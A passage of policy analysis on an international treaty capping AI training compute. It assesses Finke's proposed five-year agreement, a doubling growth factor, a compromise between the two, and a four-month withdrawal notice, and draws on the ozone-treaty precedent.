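Finke ranks accuracy first, which counts against a growth factor. A growth factor works like a series of fixed time limits, because the compute limit doubles each year whether or not anyone has learned to make larger models safe. Progress in preparedness scores best on accuracy, but no one has yet defined it well enough to write into an agreement. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions. If the parties still can't agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

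The recommended option is the only one without a grade for accuracy, so its merit depends entirely on what the new organisation devises. A precedent from environmental law suggests that this can work. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 with hardly any binding restrictions, then agreed on binding ones two years later in the Montreal Protocol. As Finke notes, AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, which is why the compute limit would have to apply from the start. A flat limit would not stop progress during those five years, because effective compute would still grow 243-fold if methods improved threefold a year.

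A workable compromise would combine a growth factor with Finke's conditions. The limit could double in 2028 and 2029, as in the example, so that developers knew what to expect and governments had a reason to sign. After that it would stay at 4 × 10²⁷ unless the members agreed that developers had met stated safety conditions. If methods improved sixfold a year, effective compute would be 4 times the planned level in 2029 and would stay there, instead of that multiple doubling every year. The members would also have two years of data on methods before they had to decide anything.

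Members that lead in AI might find a freeze intolerable and leave. Finke chose the four-month notice period for a different case, in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice could still stay ahead of that country. The same clause would give the other members four months' warning of a departure. In that time the largest run grows by about 70% at the fivefold rate. But a notice period is a treaty provision, and a member of a Basel-style network has made no binding promise to withdraw from. It could simply repeal its own law or stop enforcing it. National laws would therefore have to require the notice themselves, for example by barring a regulator from approving a run above the limit until four months after it has told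 the other members. A legislature could repeal that rule too, though it would have to do so in public.
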